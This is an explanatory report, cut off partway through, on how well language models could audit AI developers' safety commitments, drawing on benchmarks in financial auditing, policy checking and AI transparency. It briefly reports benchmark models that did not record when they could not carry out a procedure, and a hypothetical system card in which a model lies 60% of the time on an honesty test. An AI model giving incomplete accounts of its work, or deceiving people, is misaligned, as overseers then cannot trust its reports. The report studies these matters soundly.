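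ContractNLI (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) tests whether a model can judge how a statement relates to a contract. Brackin describes it as a set of 607 annotated contracts for testing inference over whole documents. The contracts are non-disclosure agreements. For each one, the model receives a statement, such as that the recipient may share confidential information with its employees, and decides whether the contract implies it, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers call this task entailment, or natural language inference.

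The three answers resemble an audit's verdicts. If a company promised to test a model for cyber risk before release, its system card might imply that it did, imply that it did not, or do neither, in which case the verdict would be "no public evidence".

Models that judge entailment well in everyday language have not always done so in law. Brackin notes that models trained on general examples score above 90% on general tests, but that one such model scored only 66.34% on a 2023 test of whether statutes support a conclusion. That model was small and specialised, so its score is a poor guide to what the largest models can do now. Still, the gap shows why a high score on general reading tests cannot replace a test on safety frameworks.

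### Why negation and exceptions cause errors

A single "not" reverses a promise, but it may not be next to the verb it affects. In 28.2% of the policies that PolicyLint analysed, at least one negation was more than a word away from its verb, so earlier tools that looked only for pairs such as "not share" would have missed it. A negation can also affect a later verb. In "We do not require you to disclose any personal information", "not" applies to "require" but also changes the meaning of "disclose".

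Exceptions are harder because they create two claims with opposite meanings. PolicyLint splits "We will not collect your personal information except for your name" into a promise not to collect personal information and a statement that the company collects names. Without a special rule, the program would report that the company had contradicted itself. Conditions cause a worse problem because PolicyLint cannot extract them, as Andow and colleagues acknowledge. The program turns a promise not to collect personal information without consent into a claim that the company collects it.

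Koreeda and Manning also found that negation by exception made ContractNLI difficult for 2021 models. Newer models don't depend on hand-written grammar rules, and some of their successes involve this kind of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro found that TikTok's policy rules out sharing personal information for one form of targeted advertising, while a long sentence elsewhere allows sharing with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Aryal and colleagues accepted this as a contradiction because the broader purpose might include the narrower one, though a lawyer for TikTok could reasonably reply that it doesn't have to.

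Safety frameworks contain many promises of this form. If a developer promises not to release a model above a certain risk level unless particular safeguards are in place, releasing such a model is a breach only if the safeguards are missing. The auditor has to check the risk level, the safeguards and the timing. The exception may also be in a different section from the promise.

### Citations that do not support the answer

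Legal research tools that use language models can still make errors when they retrieve real legal documents before answering. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), tested commercial tools of this kind on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated in 43%.

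The researchers tested these tools in 2024, so the rates should not be applied to current products. The more lasting finding is that retrieval reduced the errors without eliminating them, because a tool can link to a real case and still misstate what the court decided. In an audit of safety commitments, software can easily check that a quotation appears in a system card, but deciding whether the quotation supports a verdict of "kept" is another entailment question, which a second model can also get wrong.

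### What outsiders can observe

The researchers who measured app behaviour never needed the app's developer to give them access. They could download the app, read its code, run it on a phone they controlled and intercept its traffic. An AI developer's customers can test a released model in a somewhat similar way, by giving it instructions and recording its answers, but they cannot observe the company's internal work, such as its risk assessments or its protection of model weights.

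PoliCheck had the same limit, because it could not detect data that a company shared from its own servers. It found 622 apps that sent nothing directly to third parties, but the policies of 249 of them said the company might share data with others. Andow and colleagues note that this sharing could happen between servers. For those apps, the policy was the only evidence of sharing, just as a system card is often the only public evidence of the tests a developer ran before releasing a model.

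## What has automated checking of financial and climate reports shown?

Financial auditors already do the kind of checking that safety commitments need. Accounting standards such as the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which an independent board writes, contain thousands of paragraphs about what a company must report and how. For each requirement that applies, the auditor finds the passage of the company's report that should meet it, such as a note on leases, and decides whether it does. Auditors also check the report against underlying records, for instance by tracing a reported sale to an invoice and a shipping record. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, and their 2026 results are the best available guide to what a current model could do as an auditor if it had good evidence.

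### How well current models do an auditor's work

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on tasks that audit firms usually assign to junior staff. The benchmark covers six invented companies, with an average of 179 files each, including the company's own records and evidence from third parties. In each of the 45 main tasks, the model had to complete a workpaper, a spreadsheet in which auditors record their checks, evidence and conclusions. Licensed accountants prepared or reviewed the correct answers. A workpaper passed only if it met every applicable criterion, about ten on average.

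Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing on 69% of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 66% and GPT-6 Astra on 44%. Opus 5.5 met 96% of the individual criteria, so its failed workpapers were mostly right. Its pass rate is consistent with that accuracy, because a model that gets each of ten items right 96% of the time, independently, gets all ten right about 65% of the time. An auditor model with the same accuracy would make about four mistakes in an audit of 100 checks, and a reader wouldn't know which checks were wrong.

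Each model tried every task eight times, and Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44% of the tasks. That figure would have been about 5% if its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, so it can evidently complete some workpapers reliably but not others. Repeating a check could therefore help an auditor find the less reliable verdicts, though it would miss any mistake the model makes every time.

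Accountants who read the failed workpapers found several recurring errors, and three of them would matter in an audit of safety commitments:

- Some models looked only in the most obvious file and concluded that the information wasn't available, when another file contained it. In one case the detail was missing from a schedule of shipping cutoffs but present in the full shipping log. An auditor model that did this would wrongly report "no public evidence".
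- Some confirmed what customers owed against a report that the client had prepared, when they should have used a bank statement.
- Some were reluctant to leave an item open. When the files lacked what a procedure needed, they used whatever was there and did not record that they couldn't carry out the procedure.

The models were fast and cheap. Opus 5.5 took 11 minutes and cost $3.30 per workpaper on average, while accountants on the project estimated that the same tasks would take a person two to twelve hours, excluding senior review. Checking the model's work would use up some of that saving, and the models made checking harder by writing at length about how they reached an answer and less clearly about what the evidence showed. Models can also do part of the review. When Huang and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to correct any errors in completed workpapers, the share that passed rose from 29%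 to 62%, but the models they tested also made some workpapers worse.

These scores probably overstate how well the same models would do on a real audit. The researchers deliberately limited errors and ambiguities in the invented companies' files, and the criteria covered only part of each workpaper. Most of the researchers worked for Modus Audit, the company that supported the project.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, in combination with five agent programs on 67 audit cases built from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In each case, the model had to find a reported figure and recalculate it from related figures in the filing. The best combination got 55% of the cases right. DeepSeek-V3.2's score ranged from 16% to 47% depending on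 which program ran it. An accuracy figure for an auditor model therefore means little without details of the tools and instructions used.

### Finding a passage and judging it are different skills

A search program finds text that resembles a requirement, so it can match a note about leases to a requirement about leases even if the note omits the required figures. Judging whether the note meets the requirement means working out what must be disclosed and checking each part. A system can be good at searching and poor at judging, or the reverse, and a single score for the whole process doesn't show which step failed.

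Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, measured finding evidence separately from judging it. They collected 39,404 paragraphs from 329 annual financial statements, mostly those of small and medium-sized Canadian companies, and 3,489 paragraphs of the standards. For requirements that were not in its training data, their best search program placed 45% of the relevant passages in its top 15 results, so more than half of the relevant evidence was missing before any judging began. The program was small and ranked passages only once, so a current model that can rewrite its search and try again would probably do better.

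In the judging test, three models from 2025 each labelled 20,000 pairs of a requirement and a passage as "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". All three agreed on 56% of the pairs. Human analysts labelled nearly all the rest, and the researchers used these harder pairs to score the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 71%. Its plain accuracy was 73.7%, slightly below the 73.9% it would have scored by always answering "not applicable". GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of these pairs and was right on only 18%.

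One strongly biased model can make a majority vote less reliable. A majority vote among the three models scored 67%, below Gemini alone. Akasukpe and colleagues then trained another program on the analysts' labels, using both the models' answers and the text of each pair, so it could learn which model to trust on which kind of passage. This program scored 82%. Anyone combining several auditor models should therefore expect to need human verdicts for training, and new ones when the models change.

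People found these pairs hard as well. Three junior analysts labelled 161 of them independently, and any two agreed 66% of the time on average (kappa 0.39), so professional standards evidently leave plenty of room for judgement. Their agreement was lower than that of the two people who scored the White House commitments, but the accounting pairs were ones on which the models had already disagreed.

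A label of "not complied" in this test means only that one passage fails to meet the requirement, though another passage in the same report may meet it. To claim that the company breached the requirement, an auditor has to show that nothing in the whole report meets it. The same applies to a system card, where a test result may be in an appendix or a separate document.

### Where this line of research began

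The split between finding and judging comes from earlier work by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the accounting firm PwC Germany. PwC's auditors already had software that matched each requirement to likely passages, but they still had to decide whether those passages complied. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could take over that decision. The experiments date from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

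The researchers used 100 requirements from ten IFRS reports and 120 labelled items from reports under German accounting law. PwC auditors supplied the correct answers. The researchers gave eight differently worded instructions to each of six models, three versions of Meta's Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT. GPT-4 was the best overall, with an average F1 score of 72% on the IFRS reports and 59% on the German ones.

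PwC most wanted to avoid approving a passage that did not comply. Berger and colleagues singled out the largest Llama 2 model for this, which had an F1 score of 87.5% at identifying non-compliance in the IFRS reports. But 82 of the 100 correct answers were "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 90%. Test sets for safety commitments could easily have the same problem in reverse, since a careful company may have kept most of the commitments being checked.

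None of the six models handled the "unclear" label well, although the auditors had applied it to 23 of the 120 German items. This suggests that a model auditing safety commitments may hardly ever choose the verdict "undecidable from the wording", even when allowed to. Overall accuracy won't reveal the problem if such cases are rare.

### When missing information looks like an error

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell correct financial statements from ones with a changed number. The test used simplified statements from 43 large American companies and 62 further versions with an inserted error. Nine of the 14 models that completed the test flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them.

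The models' arithmetic was usually correct. GPT-4.1, for example, added up Cisco's cash, inventory and unpaid customer bills, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the company's total current assets were $35.0 billion. The rest was other assets that the simplified statement left out. Panda attributes 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms to real but harmless differences like this one. The instructions probably made the problem worse, since they listed simplified formulas for the models to check and Panda used only one main version of the instructions. But a safety audit could easily run into the same error, because a system card is a summary and a model told to look for breaches could treat any omission as one.

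Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms, although some errors were easy to spot because the changed numbers had odd decimals. When Panda rounded the changed numbers, the model found 79% of the errors. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged every correct statement. A newer model can therefore be a worse auditor under the same instructions, so people running audits should test each new version on cases known to contain no errors.

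Programs that applied fixed rules also either missed errors or raised false alarms. One that checked 15 accounting relationships raised no false alarms but caught only about half the errors. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every correct statement, because some of the new rules assumed that the simplified statements were complete.

Models do better on this point when they can see the underlying records. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a company's transactions as well as its financial statement. Neither model flagged a correct statement. They started with 371 real statements and inserted errors such as a missing row, a wrong number or an item in the wrong category. Real transaction records are mostly confidential, so they had GPT-4 invent transactions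 that added up to each line. These invented records made the comparison much easier than with a real company's ledger.

Their test had five stages: notice that something is wrong, identify the error, explain how to fix it, cite the accounting standard and correct the statement. GPT-4's results, each from a sample of 150 statements, show which stages it did poorly on.

| What GPT-4 had to do | One error | Several errors |
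|---|---|---|
| Notice that something was wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 90% | 75% |
| Find the wrong entry | 74% | 59% |
| Cite the right standard first | 26% | 19% |
| Cite it among the top five | 52% | 40% |
| Succeed at every stage | 4% | 3% |

The figures for naming the type of error are uncertain, because the researchers' own discussion gives GPT-4's score as about 50%. The citation scores also partly reflect the search tool used to look up the standards. GPT-4 is several generations old, and Opus 5.5's success rates on whole workpapers suggest that current models would complete far more of these audits. Noticing that something is wrong is much easier than identifying the rule it breaks, and that difference is more likely to last than the scores themselves. A verdict that a commitment was broken is of little use unless it names the obligation.

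A later test, *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), produced a similar pattern even when the models were given all the rules. It tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 16 accounting rules. The best score was 74% for deciding whether a statement followed one given rule, 69% for identifying which rule it broke, and 34% for listing every violation when there were several. On the last task, the best model detected that something was wrong 80% of the time but usually gave an incomplete or incorrect list. These models are also less capable than current ones, but the results still favour giving an auditor model one obligation at a time, as the privacy research did.

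### Statements written to mislead

A company can follow disclosure rules and still give a false impression. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) collects 294 misleading passages from company filings in cases where the SEC later took enforcement action. A typical passage would credit customer demand for the company's growth and leave out that the company recorded sales too early. When shown only the passage, GPT-5.5 identified 4% of them as misleading. The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, identified 24.5%.

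These scores are weak evidence of the models' judgement. Every passage in the test was misleading, so a model that called everything misleading would have scored 100%, and Liu and colleagues could not measure false alarms. The passages also often contained no sign that they were misleading, since the people who labelled them had the enforcement record and the models did not. In a separate task with 34 cases, the models received the corrected accounts and management's explanation, and rejected the explanation almost every time. All 34 explanations were misleading, so that score has the same weakness. Even so, the low scores on the passages show that reading a company's own words carefully gives little protection when they leave out the important fact.

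### Climate promises and cheap talk

Climate reports are closer to safety frameworks than financial statements are, because financial statements mostly describe the past, while climate reports contain promises about the future, often in the company's own words. Researchers call a promise "cheap talk" when it is so vague that a company risks little by making it.

Researchers use software to label the text by whether it makes a commitment and, separately, whether it is specific. "We are committed to a greener future" is a commitment with nothing to check. "We will halve emissions from our factories by 2030, compared with 2020" gives a quantity, a scope, a deadline and a baseline. A company can also be specific without promising anything, for instance by describing a solar plant it has already built.

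*Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which used language models to analyse corporate reports, found that 86.5% of companies made explicit climate commitments and 77.6% gave specific, verifiable disclosures. Among companies without a commitment, 42.9% still gave such disclosures. If these shares all describe the same set of companies, about one in six companies with a commitment gave no such disclosures. That share is a rough measure of empty commitments, and probably an underestimate, because a company can be specific about one project and vague about its main promise.

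Testing whether companies with vague reports later behaved worse requires comparing the labels with each company's later emissions. That comparison could easily be misread, because companies in polluting industries might both write more vaguely and emit more for other reasons. Safety commitments are harder to test this way, since few have a regularly reported outcome like emissions.

The same two questions would still be useful at the start of a safety audit. A model could sort a framework's sentences into specific commitments, vague commitments and descriptions, and people could then decide which vague commitments anyone can check. The sorting would need regular review, because a company that knows how software scores its wording can tailor that wording to the software.

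### What audit firms use, and what they can see

Auditors use language software in real audits, mostly to support human staff. PwC Germany has its passage-matching tools, and Akasukpe and colleagues report that all four of the largest accounting firms have publicly deployed AI for work such as assessing risks and testing transactions. They also cite research that linked audit firms' investment in AI to fewer corrections of published accounts, though firms that invest more may also be better in other ways. The large firms' tools are proprietary and have no published accuracy figures for checking individual IFRS requirements, so outsiders can't compare them with the models in these tests.

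The most important difference for safety commitments is the evidence available to the auditor. A financial auditor has legal access to the company's ledgers and can compare them with evidence from banks and customers. An outsider who checks an AI developer usually has only what the developer published. In the terms of *FinancialAuditBench*, a system card is a record prepared by the client, and there may be no independent record to check it against. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) think an auditor's independence should depend partly on whether the evidence is self-reported.

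A company also can't remove an IFRS requirement it dislikes, whereas an AI developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it. Yearly audits like those Illinois plans from 2028 could give auditors better evidence, but the developer would still write most of the criteria.

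## How well do language models find and judge AI developers' documents?

Auditing a safety commitment means finding evidence and deciding what it proves. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, using AI developers' documents or imitations of them. The best evidence on searching comes from an index of how much AI companies disclose, for which researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. Most tests of judgement check documents against the EU AI Act rather than a company's own promises, so they are less direct evidence of how well models would audit safety commitments.

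### Searching company websites

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, such as whether a company publishes its risk thresholds or the energy it used to train its main model. Seven companies reported on themselves. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers searched their websites, papers, model cards and code repositories. They also gave the same task to an agent built on Claude 4, which is made by Anthropic, one of the six companies.

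For each indicator, the agent received a definition, detailed criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could run up to ten web searches, restricted to the company's own sites, and open any PDFs it found. It then returned a score, its evidence, a list of what was missing and a justification. The researchers used the agent's evidence and justifications but set every published score themselves.

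For the average company, people found more than the agent on 8 of the 100 indicators and less on 13.

| Subject of the indicators | People found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other resources used to build the model (34 indicators) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model, its tests and its release (30) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use, monitoring and accountability (36) | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 | 8 | 13 |

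Wan and colleagues think the agent did badly on resources because facts about resources are usually in a few technical documents that need close reading. Facts about use and accountability, such as a policy on whistleblowers or a reward for reporting flaws, are scattered over many pages. A safety audit needs both kinds of facts, since the result of a test for dangerous capabilities may be deep inside a system card, while the security policy that a framework mentions may be on a help page.

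The agent also missed more for companies that disclosed more. It fell short on 16 indicators for Alibaba and 9 each for Anthropic and DeepSeek, but on only 4 to 6 for Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, the three companies that disclosed least. Language may have contributed, since some of the Chinese companies' documents were not in English. Still, the developers with the most detailed safety commitments also tend to publish a lot, so the agent probably falls short on more than the average of 8 indicators for them.

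Experienced researchers also missed something on 13 indicators per company, so a verdict of "no public evidence" would be safer after both human and model searches. Even then, the company may know of more evidence. When Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their draft scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 19 indicators on average, and scores rose by almost 10 points. Part of that rise came from new information, so it doesn't measure how much the searches had missed.

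People mostly erred by missing relevant passages, but the agent also returned passages that only looked relevant. Removing these often took deep knowledge of the subject, and the agent's long-winded answers made this harder. Wan and colleagues do not report how many irrelevant passages the agent returned, so its precision is unknown.

Current models would probably read long documents better than Claude 4, which came out in May 2025. Stopping too early may be a more persistent problem, since some 2026 models still did it when Huang and colleagues tested them on audit workpapers.

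### Following references to the right document

A search can fail because it covers too few documents. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured what the publishers of 26 code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing, which includes consent for the use of data, pay for workers and energy use. A language model scored each topic out of 5. The average score was 1.77 when it read only the model cards, and rose to 2.82 when the study's software also followed references in and around the cards to papers, dataset descriptions and other documents.

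One existing tool, which lists the components of an AI system, correctly identified the technical paper for a version of the open model OLMo 2 but did not read it. The tool reported the model's energy use as missing, although the paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining.

The scope of the search can reverse a conclusion about whether disclosure is improving. Xu and colleagues looked for large changes in disclosure between one release and the next. They found 14 declines and 7 improvements when they used only the model cards, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they used a wider set of documents.

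Most of the improvement came from documents that publishers had listed in structured data, which ordinary software can follow without a language model. Matching a document to the model it describes is harder. Publishers often use one paper for a whole family of models, and Xu and colleagues found several references that linked evidence to the wrong model or version. This matters for any obligation that a new release triggers, because a risk assessment of the previous version can't show that the developer assessed the new one.

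Searching by section title would not help much because titles vary widely. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, counted 947 different section names in 100 model cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A language model can recognise when differently named sections cover the same topic, which is a good reason to use one for this step.

### Agreement with legal experts

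*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models agree with people on whether an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. Companies publish little of the technical documentation that the Act requires, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write some. The model invented a system for one of eight uses, such as credit scoring or exam proctoring, planned whether and how the system would breach one article of the Act, and wrote an excerpt to match. The 120 excerpts cover five articles, on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

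Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts' probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three people rating each excerpt. They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, giving a median of 4 out of 5. Ten models then rated the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the experts' median.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the experts, in points |
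|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The experts agreed less well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it also works when different people rate different items. It compares how much raters disagree about the same item with how much they would disagree if all the ratings were shuffled at random.

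Gemini seems to have judged about as well as another careful expert would have. Its score of 0.863 is higher than the experts' alpha of 0.651, but this doesn't show that it was the better judge, because Marino and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of three people, which smooths out individual quirks, while alpha compares single experts with each other. If the experts' errors were independent, a fourth person as consistent as they were would score roughly 0.74 against the average of the other three. Two of the six experts also had strong and opposite biases, one harsh and one generous. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786 and the estimate for a fourth person to about 0.85.

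The median can also hide disagreement between experts. For one excerpt on risk management in credit scoring, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 would match the median, even though one expert thought compliance very unlikely. In an audit, a check like that might belong under "undecidable from the wording", but a score based on medians gives a model no credit for classifying it that way.

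Half of the models were lenient on average. The most lenient, o3 mini, rated compliance higher than the experts did on 54% of the excerpts and lower on only 2%. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts in nearly the same order as the experts but rated them too generously. Telling it to be harsh reduced the leniency but made its ratings less accurate in other ways. Leniency would be harmful in a safety audit because breached commitments would be judged "kept", and nobody would then have a reason to check them.

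### What invented documents leave untested

The excerpts in *AIReg-Bench* were easier to judge than real evidence because each concerned a single article, and the model received that article's text with the excerpt. An auditor of a safety framework may have to combine a definition in one section, a threshold in another and an exception in an appendix, then compare them with a system card published months later.

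Most of the excerpts also contained a fault to find, because GPT-4.1 mini had planned them around a particular breach. A real developer that skipped a test would probably not mention it, and the auditor would have to interpret the omission. Models might also find text by another language model easier to interpret than text by a company's lawyers, although Marino and colleagues did not test this.

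They also acknowledge that real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, while the models gave one answer about a fixed document. They add that companies may tailor their documentation to the models that assess it, and that the experts' ratings reflect the AI Act as people understood it in September 2025, before courts had interpreted it.

A test of a tool called PASTA (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) included many more comparisons in which nothing was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 compared each section of a model card with the articles of five laws and bills, including the AI Act and California's privacy law, and scored each pair from 0 (no violation) to 5 (clear violation). Checking one card against all five took less than two minutes and cost about $3. Three lawyers rated 324 of the pairs by hand, taking almost nine hours each on average.

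PASTA came within one point of the lawyers' median on 94% of the pairs, but this is a weak result because most pairs had little or no violation, so a tool that always answered 0 would also have scored well. The rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 would mean that PASTA and the lawyers ranked the pairs identically by severity. When the lawyers saw a serious violation, PASTA tended to score it lower than they did. Yang and colleagues call this conservative, but for an auditor it means that PASTA is lenient about the worst cases.

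The sample also provides little evidence about recall. Yang and colleagues chose the six sections of each card in which PASTA had reported the most severe violations on average. If PASTA had overlooked a violation in another section, the lawyers would not have seen it.

### Smaller questions and clearer criteria

Xu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on judging real documents. For each document and topic, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions about the evidence, from general to specific, and gave a quotation for each yes. Software, rather than the model, turned the answers into an overall score and rejected some quotations that plainly did not support the answer. On a sample of 230 document-topic pairs that people had also marked, weighted kappa was 0.80 between the system and people, compared with 0.87 between people.

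That is close to human performance on real publishers' documents. But the questions were about how much a document disclosed, not whether the publisher had behaved well. Deciding whether a company kept a promise usually takes another step.

People also agree more when they have precise criteria. Two members of Wan and colleagues' team scored every company on all 100 indicators, using reports that gathered the evidence in one place, and agreed 89.4% of the time. After a rough correction for chance, that is a kappa of about 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the two people who scored the White House commitments. Each indicator had detailed criteria and examples, which probably explain much of the difference.

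*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports another test of narrow criteria, a 2026 competition in which eight systems answered 110 questions about the AI Act. Each question had a checklist of up to five points that a good answer must include, and GPT-5.4 decided whether each answer met each point. A person reviewed 50 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. About half came from cases in which GPT-5.4 had failed an answer or given different verdicts on repeat runs, so the sample was not easy. Agreement on all 50 decisions is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

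The competition mainly aimed to test whether assistants built for regulatory work beat general models. Only two of the five specialist systems, from Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, scored higher overall than all three general ones. The overall score also took speed, brevity and tone into account. GPT-5.5 with a simple retrieval program answered 89% of questions fully correctly, about the same share as those two systems. A specialist product therefore still needs testing, and a small organisation could start with a general model.

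These questions tested knowledge of the law, not the ability to judge documents, but some of the failures would carry over to an audit. The systems were better at naming the right article than the right paragraph. GPT-5.5 with web search cited 99% of the expected articles, but only 90% when the paragraph also had to match, and an older search model dropped from 83% to 54%. Such errors would matter in auditing a safety framework, where a neighbouring paragraph may contain a different obligation.

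Almost all of the systems also hedged when the question writer expected a clear no. Asked whether an AI system that only removes duplicate records for a high-risk use is itself high-risk, they typically answered "not necessarily" and failed. Virgolin and colleagues accept that these failures may partly reflect the writer's preference. A developer could fairly complain if an auditor model did the opposite and gave a firm verdict that the wording didn't support.

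The work can only be split into so many small questions, because each one takes time and money. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 could handle about 10 to 15 comparisons in one request. With more, its answers became shorter and less accurate, and often left out important details of the law.

### Why xAI scored 80% in one study and 14 in another

Mamirov and colleagues went furthest in automating the process. For each topic on a list, such as child safety or jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), their pipeline generates search queries and collects passages through Perplexity's search service. Three language models separately label the topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the pipeline uses the majority label. A weighted sum of the labels gives each AI model a percentage score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

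It rated xAI's documentation at about 80%, level with Anthropic's and Microsoft's. Wan and colleagues, who used human scorers, gave xAI 14 out of 100, tied with Midjourney for last place.

Part of the gap comes from timing. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3 and gathered most of their evidence in mid-2025. Mamirov and colleagues were still collecting documents that December, and those they reviewed when designing their list of topics included a November model card for Grok 4.1. In between, xAI had published a new safety framework, so its safety documents had probably improved. But timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the pipeline also rated Meta at about 80%, and its dataset included Llama 4, the model for which Wan and colleagues gave Meta less than half marks.

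The two studies also weighted topics differently. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, while training data, hardware and energy make up 20%. Wan and colleagues devote 34 of their 100 indicators to the resources used to build a model, and xAI satisfied at most 3 of these. But the choice of topics can't account for most of the gap, because xAI satisfied no more than a fifth of the other 66 indicators.

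The standard for earning a point probably matters more. The pipeline gives full credit for substantive, specific information and apparently gives partial credit for a vague mention. Wan and colleagues give a point only when a disclosure meets every criterion for the indicator. For example, a developer must list the capabilities that it specifically optimised in the later stages of training. In earlier editions, any clear description of several capabilities was enough, even if incomplete.

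A transparency score means little without its criteria, because tightening them can lower scores even if companies disclose as much as before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell by 17 points from the previous year, to 41 out of 100, after the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. The average also fell because some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose, and fewer companies agreed to report on themselves.

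The pipeline also drew on a broader range of sources than Wan and colleagues, who accepted only what a company had published itself. A general web search can return other people's descriptions of a model, or pages about a different version, and the three labelling models might credit the company for what those pages say.

The labelling models may also have been too generous. Mamirov and colleagues say they validated the pipeline on many kinds of AI model, but this showed only that it could process varied documents. They report no comparison with human labels. A majority vote helps little if all three models err in the same direction, as several models did in *AIReg-Bench*. To check whether the labels were right, people would need to label a sample of a few hundred topics, which would cost far more than $3.

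Anthropic's results give another reason for doubt. Wan and colleagues placed Anthropic in a middle group of companies that scored between 26 and 46, at least 12 points above xAI, but the pipeline gave the two companies about the same score. xAI may have caught up by the time the pipeline ran, but a measure that gives several leading developers about 80% does little to distinguish them.

Such a pipeline could still help an auditor decide where to look. The 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points for documentation of deceptive behaviour. If the labels are roughly right, most of these models' documents have little or nothing on a topic that several safety frameworks address. The auditor could then check the "absent" labels by hand for the developers that promised to test for deception.

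A high completeness score would not show whether a developer kept such a promise. Suppose an xAI system card described the MASK honesty test in full and reported that the model lied 60% of the time. The pipeline would probably label the topic "detailed" and award full marks. But xAI's framework sets the limit at 50%, so the same passage would be evidence of a breach if xAI had released the model.

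## How would a language model audit of one commitment work, step by step?

An audit has to start from the commitment, because a thorough system card can still describe conduct that breaks it. Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, on safety frameworks, government rules and company policies. The procedure in the table combines their methods, and no published system appears to carry out all of it. The closest is the system in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. It covers archiving, extraction and review, but it tracks changes in the documents rather than whether developers comply with them.

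| Step | What the model does | What a person does | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Archive | Nothing, as ordinary software can save and compare files | Confirms that each file is the right document | Every version, with its date, source and digital fingerprint |
| 2. Extract obligations | Splits the text into actor, action, trigger, deadline, expected evidence and exceptions | Settles unclear wording before looking at evidence | Each obligation, its source sentence and the chosen reading |
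| 3. Detect triggers | Reads announcements and flags events that might count | Decides which ones do | All flagged events, with reasons for rejecting any |
| 4. Retrieve evidence | Writes searches, follows links and collects passages | Decides when the search has gone far enough | Searches, documents covered and passages found |
| 5. Judge | Picks one of the four verdicts and quotes its evidence | Writes the instructions in advance | Model version, instructions and full output |
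| 6. Review | Nothing | Confirms or changes the verdict | Both verdicts and the reason for any change |
| 7. Ask the company | Drafts a question about the missing evidence | Sends it and weighs the answer | Question, answer and dates |
| 8. Publish and correct | Repeats the check when a document changes | Approves the verdict and any correction | The dated verdict and all later corrections |

The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers is a good test of the procedure. On 14 September 2026, Nolan and Forlini reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. By their account, OpenAI had said it would give each new model a tier in all four risk categories. They found no mention of the tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. If OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers, the audit would mark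 all 12 checks (four categories in each of three system cards) as "broken".

### Archiving the documents

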